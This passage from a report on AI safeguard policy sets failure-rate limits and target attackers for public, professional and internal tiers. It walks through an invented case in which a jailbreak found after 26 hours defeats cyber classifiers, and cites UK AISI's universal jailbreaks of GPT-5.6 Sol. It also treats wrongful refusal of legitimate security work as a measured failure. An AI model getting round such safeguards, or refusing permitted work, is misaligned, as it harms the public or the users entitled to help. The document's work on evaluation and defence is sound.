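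| Cyber harm | Real help with 1 in 1,000 plainly malicious requests | Real help with 1 in 1,000 requests outside the user's approved work | Agent touches a system outside its task in 1 in 10,000 tasks | 3,000 requests (30,000 tasks for internal), no failures |
| Wrongful refusal of legitimate security work | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5,000 legitimate requests, with the upper confidence limit below the permitted rate |

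The internal limit for private data is looser because the closed network keeps most leaks within the company. Even so, that limit allows about one leak a week. The company repeats these tests whenever it changes the model and, from 1 December, checks a sample of real conversations every month.

It then decides which attackers each tier must withstand. The "time to contain" is how long staff may take to stop a newly found method from working, if necessary by switching off the affected function.

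| Tier and harm | Target attacker | Evidence | Time to contain | Retest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tiers, crisis | A distressed person who rewords a request for two hours | Clinicians act out 300 such conversations and get no dangerous answer | 24 hours | 1 February 2027 |
| Public, disclosure | A skilled outsider with 80 hours and 20 ordinary accounts | 20 such testers fail to obtain planted data | 24 hours | 1 February 2027 |
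| Public, cyber | An experienced jailbreaker with 80 hours and 20 ordinary accounts | 20 such testers find no method that works on more than half of 50 unseen tasks | 24 hours | 1 February 2027 |
| Professional, disclosure | Five specialists with three months | An outside team of this kind fails to obtain a client's planted files | 4 hours | 1 February 2027 |
| Professional, cyber | The same five specialists, with or without a verified account | The team can't obtain an account, and can't get prohibited help when given one | 4 hours | 1 February 2027 |
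| Internal, disclosure | An employee with ordinary access | Testers with a staff login fail to remove planted secrets | 1 hour | 1 May 2027 |
| Internal, cyber | Ten experienced professionals with six months and a stolen staff login | An outside team that knows the system's design fails to reach the unprotected model | 1 hour | 1 May 2027 |

The target attacker becomes more capable as the tier allows more. Jailbreaking the public tier gives access to one model that many people are watching, but breaking into the internal tier gives access to a model without cyber classifiers. In the internal tier, the company relies on logins, logs and the closed network instead of refusals, because its staff need to study attacks.

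The company's budget limits the evidence. If all 20 testers fail, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of similar people would succeed in 80 hours. It could first run a cheaper automated test, like the one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, to rule out a model that is easy to break. That test wouldn't replace the testers, because its attacks don't adapt to the model's answers.

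The time to contain is also a compromise. An agent can carry out some attacks in less than an hour, so 24 hours leaves the public exposed for most of a day. The company accepts this for the public tier, whose users get less help with hacking, and sets shorter times where a break would give an attacker more help.

### When the rate is fine and the attacker target is not

By early December in the invented example, the company has reviewed 40,000 plainly malicious cyber requests from the public tier. The model gave real help with 12 of them, or 0.03%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 0.05%, so the public tier comfortably meets its limit of 0.1%.

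On 9 December, a tester with ordinary accounts finds a jailbreak after 26 hours. It works on 35 of the 50 unseen tasks. The tier was supposed to withstand 80 hours, so it misses its attacker target.

The company could be tempted to wait, because its traffic still looks good. But the jailbreak works 70% of the time, so the tier would exceed its limit as soon as about one malicious request in 1,000 used it. If the share reached one in 200, the failure rate would be about 0.38%, nearly four times the limit. The monthly sample might not show this until weeks after the method had spread. The company therefore acts on the tester's result alone:

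1. Within an hour, staff confirm the jailbreak and withdraw the claim about public cyber misuse. They try the same method on the other harms and tiers, because all the tiers use the same model. It also gets prohibited help in the professional tier.
2. Within four hours, they restrict the professional tier to projects that a member of staff has already approved.
3. Within 24 hours, they block nearly all requests about vulnerabilities in the public tier. Wrongful refusals of legitimate security work rise from 1.5% to 6%, three times the limit. The company permits this for up to 14 days and tells users why it is happening.
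4. They search the logs for similar conversations and find three accounts. They close these and warn the owners of the systems that the users had asked about. Other users may have disguised the method well enough to escape the search.
5. They train the model and its classifiers against the jailbreak and its obvious variations, and 20 new testers attack the result for 80 hours each.

If the new testers fail, the company restores the normal settings and renews the claim with a new expiry date. If one of them succeeds, the company has to choose between making a weaker claim, such as eight hours, and moving the riskier functions permanently to the professional tier, once that tier has passed its own test again. It shouldn't lift the block just because the 14 days are over. The limit on wrongful refusals forces the company to make this decision. Otherwise, a temporary block could easily become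 permanent without anyone considering the legitimate requests it refuses.

A missed failure-rate target calls for a different response. Suppose that an update in January doubles the rate of dangerous crisis answers to 2 in 1,000, while the jailbreak testers still fail to get past the safeguards. The company should go back to the earlier version and find out what changed. Closing accounts would only cut off people who need help, and the company shouldn't tolerate the higher rate just because the testers failed.

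GPT-5.6 Sol offers a real-world parallel. OpenAI forecast about as many harmful answers in ordinary use as for GPT-5.5, while UK AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. The parallel is only partial because the forecast didn't cover hacking.

OpenAI says its cyber safeguards are meant to prevent, among other things, widespread attacks on poorly defended systems by "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals and small groups". UK AISI's experts were more skilled than that and had inside information, so their jailbreaks don't prove that the safeguards failed. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many hours or how much money the attackers would have, so the jailbreaks could not count as a clear pass or failure.
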